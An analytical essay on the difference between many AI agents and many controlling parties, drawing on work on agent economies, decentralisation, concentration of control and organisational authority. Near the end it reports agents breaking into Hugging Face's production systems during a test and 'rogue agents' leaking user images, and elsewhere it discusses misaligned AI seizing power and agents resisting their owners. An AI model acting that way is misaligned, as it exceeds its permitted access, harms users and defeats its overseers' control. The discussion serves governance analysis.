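# Distributed AI Architecture versus Distributed Control over AI

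## Why many agents need not mean many powers

A distributed AI architecture divides the work of an AI system among many agents or machines. Under distributed control, several independent parties can each direct, reshape or stop part of the system, and no single party can overrule them all. The two are easy to confuse because the word "decentralised" covers both. Either can exist without the other, since one company can run ten thousand agents and, in principle, five governments could each hold a veto over a single machine.

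### One task, four agents

Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes text in and produces text in reply. An agent is a model set up with software and tools so that it can plan and carry out a task in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (by running a web search, say), and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

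Several agents can together do a job that none of them could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial analysis report. Suppose an investment fund orders one. An orchestrator agent receives the request and divides the work among three others. One searches for market news and company filings. Another, built for reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. A third runs code on those figures to find trends. The orchestrator then combines the results into a summary.

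The fund is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Each agent uses an instance of a model, meaning one running copy of it. The four agents may use four different models, or four instances of one model with different instructions and tools. The messages between them could look much the same either way.

The division of labour also doesn't determine who owns the agents. The fund might run all four itself, or run only the orchestrator and buy the searching, reading and calculating from three suppliers. The steps come in the same order either way, but a supplier can raise its price, change its model or stop providing the service.

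So far, multi-agent systems seem usually to have one owner. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues classify coding agents under "singular governance", in which one organisation governs every agent in the system.

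### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most work on making it safe assumes that it will arrive as one system from one developer, who can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general ability may instead first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

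The argument begins with the uneven skills of AI agents. A model can do very well on a hard problem and then fail an easy one, and the software around it adds to the unevenness, because a setup that helps with legal documents may hinder other work. These differences are useful once agents can pass work along, because an agent can send a task it handles badly to a better one, or split it into parts that other agents can manage. To do this, agents need a way to find and address each other, so Tomašev and colleagues emphasize shared communication standards. They suggest that the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvement in the agents themselves.

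Cost also favours having many agents. The most capable general model is more than most tasks need, and its extra quality rarely justifies its price, so businesses often pick a cheaper model that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce many specialised agents, along with routing software that sends each task to a suitable one. They add that even if top models become much cheaper, a specialist may still cost slightly less.

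That last point about cost looks solid for routine work in bulk and rather weaker for everything else. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost less than two cents in three years. A specialist at half the general model's price would save fifty cents on the task now but less than one cent then, which hardly justifies the effort of finding a supplier. A firm that runs the task a billion times at the later price would still save nearly $8 million.

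*Position* (2026) makes a theoretical case for the same conclusion, that systems of agents are a foreseeable path to AGI. It starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, a result in the mathematics of learning and search which implies that no single method is best on every conceivable problem. The theorem gives this case limited support, because AGI needs to handle only the problems that humans deal with, and nothing in the theorem prevents one model from being good at all of those.

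Tomašev and colleagues describe the outcome as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. It is a mature, decentralised economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work. "Decentralised" here means that knowledge of what needs doing, and of which agent does it well, is scattered among many buyers and sellers. Prices and individual choices combine this knowledge, so nobody has to plan the whole economy. The network might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could find one another through directories and buy the skills they lack. General ability could grow slowly as skills accumulate, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Because nobody would have set out to build such an economy, people might not notice at first that it had arrived.

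Drexler (2019) anticipated this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposed that general AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many narrower services that together cover the range of tasks, including developing new services. Drexler also observed that in AI research and development, the centralisation of organisations and the architecture of tasks are "only loosely coupled".

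Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in current groups of agents is often superficial. The "specialist" is frequently a general model with a particular prompt, and the gains often come from running many copies at once. They leave open whether this will last. If it does, a market with thousands of specialist agents could run on very few models.

### From agents to powers

In international relations, a situation is unipolar if one party can impose its will on all others, and multipolar if several parties can each resist the rest. The patchwork hypothesis seems to point to a multipolar outcome. The reasoning is roughly that advanced capability will be spread across a great many agents, none of which has all of it, so no single party will have all of it either, and power will be spread as widely as capability.

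Tomašev and colleagues do not conclude that having many agents divides power among many parties. They point out that the agents in a collective may be copies of one base model. They also propose rules for agent markets, partly because a party might gain too much power in a market or take control of the systems that enforce its rules.

The inference does have some merit. A firm that needs to do only one thing well can enter the market without the money to build a leading general model, so an economy of specialists may well have room for more firms than an economy of generalists. Suppliers also have less power over buyers who can switch between them. The problem is the second step, which treats separate agents as separate parties. Justifying that step requires showing that different agents answer to different parties, and that nobody on whom those parties depend can overrule them.

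Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, shows how far the number of agents can exceed the number of people who control them. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1.6 million agents had registered by early February, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. That is an average of about 94 agents per owner, though a few owners may have held most of them. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), described the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Even 17,000 overstated the number of people with secure control of their agents, since a fault in the database let Nagli pose as any agent and edit any post until Moltbook fixed it with Wiz's help. Because little was at stake in the posts, the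 case is weaker evidence about who holds power than about how much the two numbers can differ.

A large number of agents may even suit central direction. In a human organisation, the person at the top can talk to only a few people, so large organisations add layers of managers, each with some discretion. Genewein and colleagues expect this limit to loosen for AI because agents can exchange information very quickly and a coordinating agent could communicate directly with every member of a large group. A group of 10,000 agents therefore need not spread discretion among its members, as a staff of 10,000 people nearly always does. Genewein and colleagues describe organising such a group either as a market or through central planning, with agents that might, at the extreme, all be copies of one. Either arrangement could produce a collective more capable than its members.

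The way agents are organized also does not show who controls them. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes a lead agent that divides a research goal among specialist agents, and also small leaderless groups that deliberate like a jury. The choice affects the quality of the work, because a cautious lead agent might suppress a wild hypothesis before the others could develop it. But one laboratory can own all the agents in either arrangement.

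Some of the literature on polarity counts AI systems rather than the parties that control them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. This suits their subject, autonomous AI that seeks power for itself, because each such system is a party in its own right. It does not suit agents that act for principals. If two superintelligent systems both followed one government's orders, the world would be multipolar by their definition but unipolar by the one used here.

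Their case for preferring many systems also depends on the systems being independent of one another. They imagine that each new AGI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant system then has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems will be friendly. With twenty independently built systems, the probability that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With twenty copies of one system, it stays at or near 10 per cent, because the copies share the original's values.

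### Three networks with one wiring diagram

In this invented example, three networks, A, B and C, have the same architecture and differ only in who controls them. Each has 12,000 agents that take on jobs like the financial report. The same wiring diagram describes all three, with a point for every agent and a line wherever one agent can hand work to another.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
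|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Owners | 1 firm | 120 firms with 100 agents each | 120 firms with 100 agents each |
| Models | The same three as in B | Three models, serving 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the agents | Each owner holds its own copy |
| Machines | The same two clouds as in B | Two clouds, hosting 60 and 40 per cent of the agents | Each owner has its own |
| Jurisdiction | One state | One state | Several states |

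Of the three networks, Network B is closest to the agent economy that Tomašev and colleagues describe, with many independent firms trading specialised work. Its agents access models through the companies that make those models, and run on computers rented from two cloud providers. The percentages are shares of agents, not firms. The most widely used model has 6,000 agents and the larger cloud has 7,200, but a single firm may have agents on all three models and both clouds.

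Networks A and B are the same except that in A, one firm has bought out the other 119. Network C again has 120 owners, and each can run its agents on its own hardware with a copy of the model that it keeps itself.

A financial report could pass through the same four points on the diagram in all three networks and come out the same. But the owner of Network A can halt all 12,000 agents, while an owner in Network B or C can halt only its own 100. The diagram does not show who else could halt them over the owner's objection.

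## Distribution of machines and distribution of control

The owner of 100 agents in Network B can halt them, and so can several parties that own no agents. Describing this arrangement requires separate counts of the places where the work happens and the independent parties that have power over it.

The double meaning of "decentralised" causes confusion in computer science. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) gives the example of federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. Machine-learning researchers commonly call the method decentralised because the data is never gathered in one place. But every device depends on the server, and the engineer Paul Baran, in his 1964 classification of networks, described a network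 with everything connected to one hub as centralised.

Szeląg and colleagues use three counts to distinguish distribution from decentralisation. For any part of a system, δ is the number of running copies, λ is the number of locations where they run, and μ is the number of centres that those locations fall under. Counting centres requires first specifying what makes one, such as ownership or authority. The part is distributed if λ is greater than 1, and it is decentralised with respect to ownership if μ, counted by owner, is greater than 1. Since λ can be large while μ is 1, a system can be both distributed and centralised.

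Suppose the two clouds in Networks A and B run the 12,000 agents on 600 machines. Then δ is 12,000 and λ is 600 in both networks. The value of μ by owner is 1 in Network A and 120 in Network B. In both networks, μ is 3 by model maker (if a different company makes each model), 2 by cloud provider and 1 by state.

These counts are an incomplete measure of control because they list 120 owners and one state without recording that the state may be able to overrule every owner. They also depend on good information about ownership. Szeląg and colleagues treat a machine with no declared owner as a centre of its own, so an observer who knew nothing about the ownership of Network A would count 600 owners. That default seems backwards for judging power, since hidden common ownership is one of the main things to look for.

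Some older definitions of decentralisation come close to distributed control. Troncoso, Danezis and colleagues (2017), in *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy*, treat decentralised systems as a subset of distributed ones, in which several authorities control different components and none has everyone's full trust. This definition excludes a single machine controlled by several authorities, and Szeląg and colleagues object that even a cryptocurrency's nodes may all be in one data centre. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing digital identities, defines decentralisation by control alone. Its example is the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The system's machines are all over the world, but one organisation administers it.

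"Decentralized control" has another meaning in the technical literature on agents. In *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), it means that agents interact directly, without a manager agent to coordinate them, regardless of who owns the agents.

### Buterin's three axes

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed more precise terms for decentralisation in his essay *The Meaning of Decentralization* (February 2017, republished by FEE). A blockchain is a record, usually of payments, that many computers keep in agreement without a central record-keeper. Buterin complained that people in the field valued decentralisation above nearly everything else but rarely defined it well. He found two versions of one popular diagram with the labels "decentralised" and "distributed" switched.

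Buterin proposed three axes of decentralisation. The architectural axis concerns how many physical computers make up a system and how many of them could fail at once without bringing it down. The political axis concerns how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. The logical axis concerns whether the system behaves like a single object or a loose swarm. His rule of thumb for this axis is to imagine cutting the system in half, users included, and ask whether both halves would keep working.

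A traditional corporation is centralised on all three axes, with one head office, one chief executive and no easy way to split it. English is decentralised on all three, since it needs no central infrastructure, nobody controls its grammar, and speakers in Leeds needn't agree on usage with speakers in Delhi. The file-sharing system BitTorrent is also logically decentralised. So is a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies of web pages close to readers, but a single company controls it. Buterin classed blockchains as architecturally and politically decentralised but logically centralised, because all the computers must agree on one record. He called many of these placements rough and debatable.

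Networks A and B differ only on the political axis. Either network could probably keep working if it were split in half, provided that each half kept some agents of every speciality and access to the models.

Buterin also thought that the axes influence one another. Architectural centralisation often leads to political centralisation, presumably because whoever runs the only server can set conditions for using it. He gave two exceptions. Members of a parliament all vote in one building, but the people who maintain the building gain no real say over the laws. An online community may also use a single forum without giving the forum's owners much power, if everyone would leave as soon as the owners abused their position. Logical centralisation makes architectural and political decentralisation harder. Keeping one record identical on thousands of machines takes more work than letting each machine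 hold its own files, and people who must share a record can't settle a dispute by splitting up. Five governments that shared one AI model would face the same difficulty because they would have to agree on a single version, whereas firms in an agent market can use different models.

There is much less reason to think that spreading machines will spread control. In *RFC 9518*, a document on internet standards, Nottingham concludes that technical decentralisation has at best a limited effect on other kinds. Email is his clearest example. Its design still lets anyone run a mail server, but economic pressure has left control with fewer operators. Defences against spam have made running a server a burden, so people hand the job to specialist companies, and the operator of a small server has little recourse if a large provider rejects its messages.

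Control over blockchains has also become concentrated. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space* (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, 2021) explains how this happened in networks like Bitcoin, where computers called miners compete to add the next batch of transactions and collect a reward. A lone miner hardly ever wins, so miners combined into a handful of coordinated pools that control most of the computing power. The paper also describes blockchain governance as highly centralised. Buterin's classification of blockchains as politically decentralised now looks too generous. He had noticed part of the problem, remarking in the same essay that the people behind 90 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power could turn up at one conference.

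Control sometimes shapes architecture, as when a project distributes its machines in response to someone else's power to shut them down. Bodó and colleagues recount that legal pressure on early file-sharing networks, especially on their central nodes, pushed file-sharing projects towards more distributed designs.

### Keeping only the political sense

Yahya (2018), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in blockchain projects, replied in *The Four Horsemen of Centralization* that only the political sense deserves the word "decentralisation". Engineers already have better terms for the other senses. A system that survives the loss of some computers is "redundant" or "fault tolerant", and one with a single agreed record is "unified". Yahya observed that people who complain that a network is too centralised mostly mean that too few people have power over it.

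This is sound advice about words, but architecture is still worth studying without the label. Some layouts make it easier than others for one party to take control, and Buterin's forum, for example, is safe only while its members can leave.

Yahya defined decentralisation as the degree to which power over a network is spread across a large and representative base of independent people. A large base makes bribery and collusion harder. Independence matters because if a thousand participants all answer to one company, that company holds the power. The requirement that they be representative, meaning that their interests match those of everyone in the network, is more doubtful. If five governments each held a veto over an AI system and all used it against the public, the arrangement would be bad, but control would still be divided among them.

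a16z crypto later changed its definition, and *Defining decentralization* equates decentralisation with the absence of control. If Amazon issued a digital token whose value depended on its cloud business, the token's holders would be exposed to Amazon's power to shut that business down, whereas (on this account) nobody has such power over Bitcoin. In a submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a16z (2025) called for the elimination of operational, economic and voting control. This differs from distributed control because it means having no controllers at all. A network of AI agents that nobody could stop would meet a16z's standard but would be a very bad way to share power over AI.

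Legislators have also moved towards testing for control. Croke Fairchild's *Coordinated Control* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a US crypto bill called CLARITY, says the bill would replace the SEC's vague idea of "sufficient decentralization" with a five-factor test of coordinated control, built around one numerical threshold. Testing for coordination is sensible because, as *SoK* (2018), a survey of distributed ledgers and voting systems, warns, the authorities running a technically decentralised network can recentralise it by colluding if there are only a few of them.

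### Field offices and local governments

Public administration scholars have separate words for moving work and moving authority. According to a book chapter that Brookings (2016) posted online, governments pursued three main forms of decentralisation until the late 1980s: deconcentration, devolution and delegation. In deconcentration, a national ministry sets up field offices and gives their staff some say in decisions, while devolution transfers authority to local governments.

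Capacity4dev, a European Union site on development policy, explains the difference by what local officials may do. Deconcentrated staff can make some decisions independently, but usually within central guidelines and under considerable central oversight. Genuinely devolved authorities have a general mandate to develop their territory and look after the people in it. Under delegation, a local body, which may be private, delivers a service on behalf of the centre, which remains formally responsible.

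A transport ministry might open 50 regional offices and let each decide which roads to repair first. The office managers would make real choices, but the minister could reverse any choice and dismiss any manager. If 50 elected councils that raised their own taxes took over instead, a council could refuse to repair a road that the minister wanted repaired.

By this standard Network A is deconcentrated, however much discretion its agents have. An orchestrator might let each document-reading agent choose which filings to open, but the owner can withdraw that choice by editing a line of instructions. This kind of autonomy is like a field manager's discretion. It does not show that power has spread, although people sometimes treat it as evidence of that. An agent would have more than discretion only if it could keep acting against its owner's wishes, and it would then be a party in its own right.

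Devolved power can also be taken back. The Greater London Council, an elected body, made its own decisions for two decades but could not prevent the British Parliament from abolishing it in 1986. An account of how control is distributed therefore has to cover who could take away the power to decide, as well as who holds it today.

### Barnett's dimensions and the dependency chain

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett and a commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* (October 2024) disagreed on that question. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had suggested describing AI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities and effects) on a spectrum from concentrated in one organisation in one country to distributed across many. Barnett replied that "concentrated" was too vague and proposed three dimensions.

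The concentration of development is the extent to which a few organisations make the leading models. The concentration of service provision is the extent to which a few companies run those models for users. Many companies can provide the service even when development is concentrated, because a developer can license its model to many hosts. The concentration of control concerns who decides what AI systems do. It would be very high if every major system obeyed the US president, and very low if billions of users each directed their own system or billions of autonomous agents pursued separate goals.

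In late 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that AI development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that provision was too, but he thought control was more diffuse. A common fear about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, is that all the powerful systems will act as one agent and seize power. Barnett considered this less likely if control stayed diffuse, with many users directing their systems towards different ends, even if the models came from a few companies.

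The commenter objected that the three dimensions "form a dependency chain". Written out, the argument has these steps:

1. Nobody can control an AI without access to its hardware and software.
2. Nothing stops a party that has such access from controlling the AI.
3. If a few parties dominate either development or provision, they can therefore easily cut off everyone else.
4. During a takeoff, they probably would.
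5. If development and provision are both widely spread, control must be widely spread too.

If all this is right, control is not a separate dimension, because the other two settle it.

The need for access is almost self-evident, but people can borrow or rent access. The claim that nothing stops a party with access is much weaker. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model has the machines, but it would have to break a contract, and perhaps the law, to use the model for its own purposes. A developer can cut others off if it keeps its model on its own servers, but not if it has given out copies, since it can't take them back. The prediction about takeoff is plausible, but who has power doesn't depend on it. The last step is false because a thousand developers and a thousand hosts could all be subject to one government.

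Being able to cut off a customer is also different from being able to control what an AI does. A provider can shut down a customer's agents, but to make them work on its own behalf, it needs the model as well as the machines. A developer that hosts its own model has both.

Barnett answered that customers gain control by renting a model, because they choose its tasks and inputs and can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). He compared this to renting a server from Amazon. Amazon has the final say in a conflict, but it depends on revenue from customers and could not use all its servers itself, so it lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could strengthen the customer's position, much as bank customers control their accounts even though the bank runs them. Barnett added that the AI systems themselves might resist a host that broke its obligations.

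The argument from revenue holds in ordinary times but can fail when a host's own use of its machines becomes much more valuable. Let r be what a host earns by renting out a machine for an hour, v what the hour would be worth if it used the machine itself, and c the cost of breaking its promise, including damages and lost business. The host gains by keeping its customer as long as r + c is greater than v. With invented figures of $3 for r, $2 for c and $1 for v, the host keeps the customer, but if it can use the machine for AI research worth $8 an hour, it gains by breaking the promise. During takeoff, v might rise steeply for a company with a leading model, so the commenter chose the case that is hardest for the argument. The remaining protection is c, which depends largely on whether a court will enforce the contract and hence on the state.

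Barnett conceded that seemingly decentralised control might turn out to be concentrated because development or provision was. For example, the government might have had "real control" all along, since it could pass a law to nationalise AI. But Barnett regarded such cases as mistakes about the facts, which the framework could describe. If OpenAI could take over all the AI systems it hosts without serious consequences, then control was more concentrated than people had believed.

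That defence shows that the three dimensions are different concepts. It doesn't support Barnett's stronger claim that each can vary independently, because changes in development and provision affect who can keep control. The commenter showed that whoever controls a bottleneck can often stop everyone who depends on it, but didn't show that stopping them amounts to directing their AI.

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "control" for several abilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is relative to who has it and at what level. A fund that orders financial reports and reliably gets them can control its reports at the same time as the company that runs the servers controls the servers. Neither fact settles who would win a conflict between them.

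### Four powers over an agent

Control over an agent consists of four powers: setting its task, shaping the model behind it, stopping it, and changing the rules it runs under. A party is a controller if it holds any of these powers and can use it when others object. In Network B, different parties hold these powers.

| Power | Who holds it in Network B | Agents within one holder's reach |
|---|---|---|
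| Setting the task | Each owner | 100 |
| Shaping the model | Each model maker | 6,000, 3,600 or 2,400 |
| Stopping the agent | Each owner | 100 |
| | Each model maker, by refusing service | 6,000, 3,600 or 2,400 |
| | Each cloud provider, by switching off machines | 7,200 or 4,800 |
| | The state, if its law allows | 12,000 |
| Changing the rules | Each owner, through its agents' permissions | 100 |
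| | Each model maker or cloud provider, through its terms of service | The same numbers as for stopping |
| | The state, through its laws | 12,000 |

The numbers for model makers and cloud providers are upper limits on lasting effects, because an owner may be able to switch to another supplier. The numbers don't measure how easy switching would be.

The power to shape a model is the easiest to overlook because using it may not interrupt anything. If the maker of the most popular model releases an update that makes it leave one-off gains out of net income, up to 6,000 agents may start producing different financial reports from the same filings, even though no owner has changed an instruction. Some owners may not notice for months.

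A classification that looks complete can also omit the model maker's control. Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation specifies every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the medium through which the agents communicate. That covers tasks and most rules, but the organisation may well get its model from another company, as a firm does when it uses a commercial coding agent. Likewise, when one firm in Network A bought out the other 119, it gained the power to set all 12,000 tasks, but the three model makers kept their powers.

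Yahya made a comparable list for cryptocurrency networks. Gatekeepers decide who may take part, enforcers run the computers that apply the rules, architects can change the rules, and profiteers gain wealth that buys influence over the rest. Gatekeepers resemble parties that can stop an agent by denying it service, architects resemble those that can change its rules, and enforcers are roughly the cloud providers. Wealth is not one of the four powers over an agent, though it can buy any of them. The list understandably has no equivalent of shaping the model, since a blockchain follows published rules while a model's behaviour comes from training that outsiders may know little about.

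Yahya thought that absolute power of any one kind could probably be turned into the others, and considered the architect's power the most important for this reason. Something similar can happen with agents. A cloud provider can't set an owner's tasks, but it can threaten to switch off the owner's machines unless the owner drops a certain client. The threat works if losing the machines would hurt the owner more than losing the client, and if the provider could bear the lost income. It may not work if the owner can easily move to another cloud. Because one kind of power can't always be turned into another, there is good reason to list the powers separately before deciding who is in charge.

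### Powers that nobody uses

Most of the entries in the table describe things that may never happen. A cloud provider, for example, could go for decades without switching off a customer in good standing. Political philosophers have long debated whether a power that is never used still counts as control.

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argued that it does. On his account, one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never use it. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, when nothing forces the powerful person to take account of the interests of those affected. Pettit's model case is a slave with a kindly master, who never gives a harsh order but could. The slave therefore watches the master's moods and avoids giving offence.

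The same thing can happen to the owner of a hundred agents. An owner might turn down a profitable job investigating its cloud provider's finances for fear of annoying the provider. The provider's power would then have determined what the agents did without any threat or shutdown, so a count of past shutdowns would miss it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who understand freedom as the absence of prevention, objected that a capacity to interfere takes away little freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it. In their view, the ordinary account of freedom already covers the example of the anxious slave. If the master would punish disrespect, the slave is unable to be disrespectful and go unpunished, which is a loss of freedom on that account. If the master would never interfere, the slave has little to complain about. For a business, a 1 per cent annual risk of a shutdown costing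 $5 million is an expected loss of $50,000 a year, which the owner can weigh against the price of a second supplier.

Carter and Kramer have the stronger argument when an owner is deciding what to insure against. But probabilities are a poor basis for counting how many parties control a network, because they depend on who holds the power and what that party wants, and both can change suddenly. Whoever buys the cloud provider gains the power to switch off 7,200 agents, and the previous management's good record is little guide to how the buyer will behave. It makes sense to count an unused power when listing controllers and to use probabilities when predicting what those controllers will do.

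The definition of control needs some limit, or everyone will count as controlling everyone. Thomas Simpson argued against Pettit in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that the people who are supposed to keep a government in check could join together and dominate anyone. In Network B, 119 owners could ruin the remaining one by refusing to trade with it, but each would need the consent of others who have their own reasons to refuse. For the purpose of counting controllers, a power belongs to a party if the party can use it with means it already has and without the agreement of other independent parties. The cloud provider's switch passes this test, but the boycott doesn't. Two cloud providers acting together are harder to classify, since two companies can reach an agreement far more easily than 119.

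Contracts and laws make the test harder to apply, but it remains valid. On Pettit's account, a provider that must give reasons in court before dropping a customer has less arbitrary power than one that can drop customers at will. This supports Barnett's comparison with a bank account. In that case, some of the power has moved to the court and the state behind it, and in Network B that state is the same for all 120 owners.

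### Machines and controllers combined

One table can show both the number of machines and the number of controllers. "One controller" means that a single party can overrule all the others, even if the others hold some powers.

| | One controller | Several controllers |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | A firm's agent on a server in its own office, using the firm's own copy of a model | An AI server that runs only while each of five governments consents |
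| Many machines | A content delivery network, with servers around the world and one company in charge | Network C, whose owners hold their own models and machines in several states |

The firm and the delivery company may both have to obey a state, but that only changes which party has final control. The hypothetical five-government server belongs in the right-hand column because any one of the governments can stop the machine, but restarting it requires more than one.

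Nottingham's description of large cloud operators fits the lower left cell. These operators have many redundant components, so no single failure should bring the service down, but they generally depend on one codebase and a "unified control plane", the software through which an operator manages all its machines.

Network B belongs in the bottom row, but its column depends on whether the state can halt all 12,000 agents. No model maker or cloud provider can reach them all. If the state can halt them all, both lawfully and in practice, Network B has one controller in the table's sense, despite its 120 owners. If courts or a constitution reliably prevent the state from doing so, it has several controllers.

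## Many agents run by one firm

In Network A, one firm owns all 12,000 agents. The argument that this network spreads no power has four steps:

1. The agents carry out their principal's instructions.
2. They all have the same principal.
3. Nobody inside or outside the firm can refuse or overrule that principal.
4. All the power of the network therefore belongs to one party.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but none of the premises is exactly true. Agents decide many things that their principal never hears about, and a firm consists of many people, who may want different things. The heads of large organisations have also always needed staff, who can refuse orders. That need has probably limited leaders more than any rule inside the firm, and AI could remove it.

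### Singular governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy their own agents but accept a shared set of rules, such as those of an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

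Network A falls under singular governance. Outside companies supply its models, but this doesn't change the tier, because Reid and colleagues treat a firm and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent. A real example is a trial by the Australian telecoms company Telstra, in which agents detect unplanned outages and move critical applications to working hardware.

AI companies also use agents in their own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its agents in *When AI builds itself*. They can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic also trains the model behind them, while the owner of Network A leaves that power to its suppliers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures of AI development, including how well people oversee such agents.

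Reid and colleagues warn that a firm can wrongly believe it is still in the singular tier. If a customer uses an agent to place an order, or a supplier uses one to answer queries, an agent that the firm doesn't govern has joined the system. Suppose an investment fund sends its own agent to order a financial report from Network A and negotiate the price. The system now has 12,001 agents and two principals. The fund's agent can reject the report or buy one elsewhere, but it can't halt any of the firm's agents. The firm has less control over how the deal turns out, but nobody has gained the power to overrule it. A system can therefore leave the singular tier even if nobody else shares control of the firm's agents.

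### Formal and real authority

A firm that tells its agents to write a financial report leaves most of the decisions to them, such as which filings to trust and which trends to mention. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior usually does better to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

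In their model, a principal and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal learns how good the projects are with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite, which brings her a profit of B. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which brings her αB on average. The number α, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, measures how well his preferences match hers. She approves his proposal because picking a project blindly could be disastrous. If neither of them knows, they do nothing. Before the cost of investigating, her expected profit is

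EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

Some invented figures show what this means for Network A. If each of the 12,000 agents makes 50 decisions a day, the network makes 600,000. Forty reviewers who can each examine 200 decisions a day can review 8,000, so E is about 0.013. If an agent has the information it needs 95 per cent of the time, the agents have real authority over about 94 per cent of the decisions. Reid and colleagues call this kind of problem "oversight saturation", and Aghion and Tirole describe it in human bosses with too much to supervise.

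The agents' share is likely to grow as they improve. In the formula, checking a decision is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. With B at $100, α at 0.98 and e at 0.95, checking is worth $6.90. If α and e both rise to 0.99, it is worth $1.99, which is less than a person's time costs. A firm that cares only about average profit will therefore check its agents less as they get better. A firm that fears one catastrophic decision has reason to check more than the formula suggests. A firm could also use other agents as reviewers, which is cheaper, but reviewers built on the same model may miss the same errors.

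A firm can also let agents act without approval and step in afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation". If stopping a project costs c, the firm will do so only when the mistake would cost it more than c. Deleting a draft report is easy, but recovering money from a completed trade may be impossible. How much control the firm keeps therefore depends on what it lets its agents start.

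So the first premise is false if it means that the principal chooses what the agents do, but closer to the truth if it means that the principal sets their aims and can reverse actions it notices in time. Even this limited control can fail. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that a swarm of agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of cyber capabilities. In September 2026, Fortune's *AI agents* page carried a report that "rogue agents" at OpenAI had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

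A firm can lose some control over its network of agents without anyone else gaining it. When an agent in Network A decides which filings to trust, the firm loses some control over its reports, but no other person gets a say in them. The agent's choice depends on the model's training, the wording of a prompt, or chance. Similarly, Hugging Face gained no power from the agents that broke into its systems. In a human firm, the lost power often does pass to someone else. A division manager who knows more than head office can use that knowledge to protect colleagues, favour a town or quietly block a bad policy, gaining power that the chief executive has lost.

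If an agent can't resist its owner, any power the firm passes to it disappears, because the total amount of power that people hold isn't fixed. But if somebody has deliberately shaped the agent's habits, that person gains the discretion the firm gives up.

Aghion and Tirole's theory also suggests that AI will concentrate formal authority further. In their account, a principal gives away formal authority for two main reasons. People investigate more thoroughly when nobody can overrule them, and they accept lower pay, or give way on something else, in return for control over matters they care about. Present-day agents presumably need neither inducement, so a firm of agents can keep all formal authority at the top without losing the effort that a firm of people would lose. This could leave the agents with a great deal of real authority and the chief executive with more formal authority than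 any predecessor had.

### Several people inside one principal

The second premise treats the firm as if it were one person. The firm that bought out the other 119 to create Network A might have kept all 120 businesses as divisions, each with a manager who instructs 100 agents. Reid and colleagues observe that agents working for different people in one organisation already encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code. Two managers could give their agents conflicting aims, and the agents might then compete for the same budget.

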